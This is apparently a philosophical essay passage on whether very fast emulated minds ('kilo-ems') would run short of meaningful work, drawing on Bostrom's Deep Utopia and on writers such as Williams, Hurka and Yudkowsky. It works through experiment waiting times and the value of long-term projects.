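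Unlike the people in Bostrom's utopia, a kilo-em in a world like ours still has useful work to do, such as helping to cure diseases. But this work needs surprisingly little of its thought. A week-long experiment lasts a thousand subjective weeks for a kilo-em. A researcher who thinks about each experiment for ten of those weeks is useful to the project 1% of the time. For the other 99%, the researcher is as redundant to that project as anyone in Bostrom's utopia, so Bostrom's suggestions are worth considering.

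Enjoyment is one thing that can make a life worthwhile. Bostrom observes that a cup of tea may be as good on a person's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier, even if Shakespeare no longer interests them by then. Another is what he calls artificial purpose. People find meaning in climbing Everest although nobody needs them to, and they could set each other tasks in the same spirit. Someone might even pledge to be sad unless a friend reached the summit, so that the climb would make a real difference to somebody. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander finds this solution a little gimmicky, but he thinks a sports team with devoted supporters is a more natural version.

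The Independent describes a further suggestion, "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for someone or making a gift by hand. A machine could make a better scarf, but it wouldn't be one that a friend had knitted. Fast minds could do these things for one another without waiting. A kilo-em with human friends could still knit for them, but would wait several subjective hours to see them smile.

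Alexander doubts that sport would survive in a solved world. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict how much each weightlifter would lift, and there would be little point in watching. This objection is weaker for chess. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but two evenly matched people still don't know which of them will win, and people play at least as much as before.

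Bostrom also considers whether such lives could be meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. Hammerton replies that although Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, he does not systematically defend that theory against its rivals.

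The disagreement matters a great deal for a fast mind. If appreciation is enough, old music and other people's proofs could give meaning to thousands of subjective years. If meaning requires producing value, a kilo-em can do that too, but much of the value will depend on experiments and other people, and will arrive at their pace.

Hanson raises a more general doubt in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks Bostrom asks what people very like Bostrom would want, and has little to offer anyone who cares about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. The objection is weaker for ems at first, because they would begin with human values. But a kilo-em lives through ten thousand subjective years in a decade, about twice the length of recorded history, so nobody can say with much confidence what it would value by the end.

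### The exhaustion argument

Put together, these worries suggest an argument that fast minds would run short of worthwhile things to do:

1. A mind with speed ratio k lives k subjective years per calendar year.
2. The outside world gives it a limited number of results per calendar year.
3. Purely mental projects eventually run out or stop being worthwhile.
4. Therefore, if k is large enough and the mind lives long enough, most of its subjective years will contain nothing worth doing.

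The first premise is true only of a mind that keeps running. A mind that can pause never has to live through an empty year. If the years it skips would have been worth living, the conclusion was false, and if they would have been empty, it loses nothing by skipping them. So for a mind that controls its own speed, the argument shows at most that extra speed eventually stops being useful. The argument is a bigger problem for a mind that somebody else keeps running, or one whose friends all refuse to pause.

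To test the second premise, suppose a kilo-em has 100 projects, each of which produces a result every week. That makes 5,200 results in a calendar year, or 1,000 subjective years:

**subjective days between results = 365,000 / 5,200 = 70**

This is about as often as the human researcher in the same example, who gets one result every 77 days. The kilo-em is not short of news. What it lacks is continuity, because the next result from any particular project is 19 subjective years away. In a seventy-year subjective life, which lasts less than four calendar weeks, it would see about 365 results but only three or four from each project. Slower experiments make this much worse:

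| Time per experiment | Results per calendar year from 100 projects | Subjective time between results | Subjective time between results of one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36,500 | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 5,200 | 70 days | 19 years |
| 1 month | 1,200 | 10 months | 83 years |
| 1 year | 100 | 10 years | 1,000 years |

A fast mind can also learn from experiments that other people run. Researchers submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv in September 2026. These would reach a kilo-em at 1.3 per subjective day, which is more than most scientists read carefully. At k = 1,000,000, the same papers would arrive about two subjective years apart. The second premise therefore applies much more strongly to a very fast mind than to a kilo-em.

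The argument also applies more strongly to a large population. Ten thousand kilo-ems can all read the same paper, but if each wants 100 experiments of its own, someone has to supply a million sets of apparatus.

The third premise combines two claims, and the weaker is that mental projects run out. Gödel's theorem guarantees an endless supply of mathematical questions, though not of good ones. Mathematicians divide existing mathematics into 63 broad areas and about 6,000 narrower topics. A kilo-em that spent ten subjective years on each broad area would finish in less than eight calendar months. Spending ten subjective years on each narrow topic would take it 60 calendar years, and by then other people would have added more mathematics.

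A review of *Deep Utopia* at steve.blog (2024) argues that ideas have no upper bound, because each new idea recombines old ones and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of ideas, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If groups can be any size, their number does grow exponentially, and 100 ideas make about 10³⁰ groups. But almost all of these would be nonsense, and the calculation doesn't show how many would be interesting.

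Bostrom takes seriously the remaining claim, that mental projects stop being worthwhile. He jokes that his lectures will probably never interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. In passages Alexander quotes, Bostrom also compares a life that can no longer grow to a kaleidoscope, which has fixed rules and an inexhaustible variety of patterns. Whether the patterns would satisfy anyone depends on how different from one another they have to be.

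Yudkowsky suggests in *In Praise of Boredom* that people need novelty mainly at a middle level, between their most general activities and their most basic ones. A mathematician need not tire of mathematics as a whole, or of writing symbols on a page, but would soon tire of proving the same theorem repeatedly. This makes boredom less likely than Williams supposed, since one lasting interest can contain many different problems, but it does not answer him completely. Mathematics may have 6,000 topics, but a particular person might find only forty of them fascinating and have to become someone else to enjoy the rest.

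The argument is therefore unconvincing for a kilo-em that likes mathematics, has friends who are also fast and lives for a few calendar decades. It is stronger for a mind whose ground projects all depend on the physical world. A doctor who wants only to cure patients could read the medical literature, design treatments and play chess during the waits, but might still feel that almost all of those years were beside the point.

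### Caring about a hundred projects

That doctor might try to stay busy by rotating through a hundred projects, giving each about 1% of their attention. For a human, that is roughly one waking hour a week, and people care deeply about some things that take an hour a week, such as a phone call to a parent. But the doctor would work on each project for ten weeks and then not return to it for 19 years.

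Williams thought a person usually has several ground projects, so losing one need not destroy the reason for living. If someone had a hundred, losing one would hardly matter. That would make their life more secure, but it also suggests that few of the hundred are ground projects at all. A family doctor can care about hundreds of patients because they all belong to one practice, and the practice is the doctor's ground project.

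A fast mind could organise its experiments in the same way. Suppose it ran 100 experiments to answer one broad question, for example by testing what slows ageing in 100 species, and then used all the results in one final experiment. By Hurka's arithmetic, those 101 goals would be worth 201 units, compared with 101 if they were unrelated. They would take only two rounds. A long chain would be worth much more, but each experiment would matter because the answer depended on it.

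Long waits could still weaken the doctor's interest. Suppose an em cares 3% less about a result for every subjective year it has to wait. A result 19 years away keeps 56% of its appeal, one 83 years away keeps 8%, and one a thousand years away keeps less than a trillionth. But people don't discount everything they care about this way. Hurka borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about someone who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. Parfit thinks that if the work succeeds after that person's death, the success makes the life better, even though the person never learns of it. An em that thought about its experiments this way could start one for the sake of a result it hardly expected to enjoy.

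The work people put into something can also make them value it more. In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely reported that people would pay more for things they had assembled or folded themselves, but not if they had failed to finish them. Those experiments lasted minutes, so they are weak evidence about projects that take centuries, but they suggest that people may not value a half-finished project much while they wait to continue it.

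Having something to do while waiting probably helps. While John Mainstone waited for the pitch to fall, he looked after the apparatus and talked to visitors about it. A gardener who plants an oak can water it. A kilo-em whose samples sit in a sealed incubator for a week can't tend them in this way, although it could keep working on the theory behind the experiment.

An em that stays awake during a long experiment may stop caring about the result before it arrives. It might start a trial that takes a calendar month at age 30 because it passionately wants to cure a disease. By the time it receives the result at 113, it may have spent sixty years on number theory and forgotten what the trial was for. An em that pauses during the trial will wake up caring about the result as much as it did at the start.
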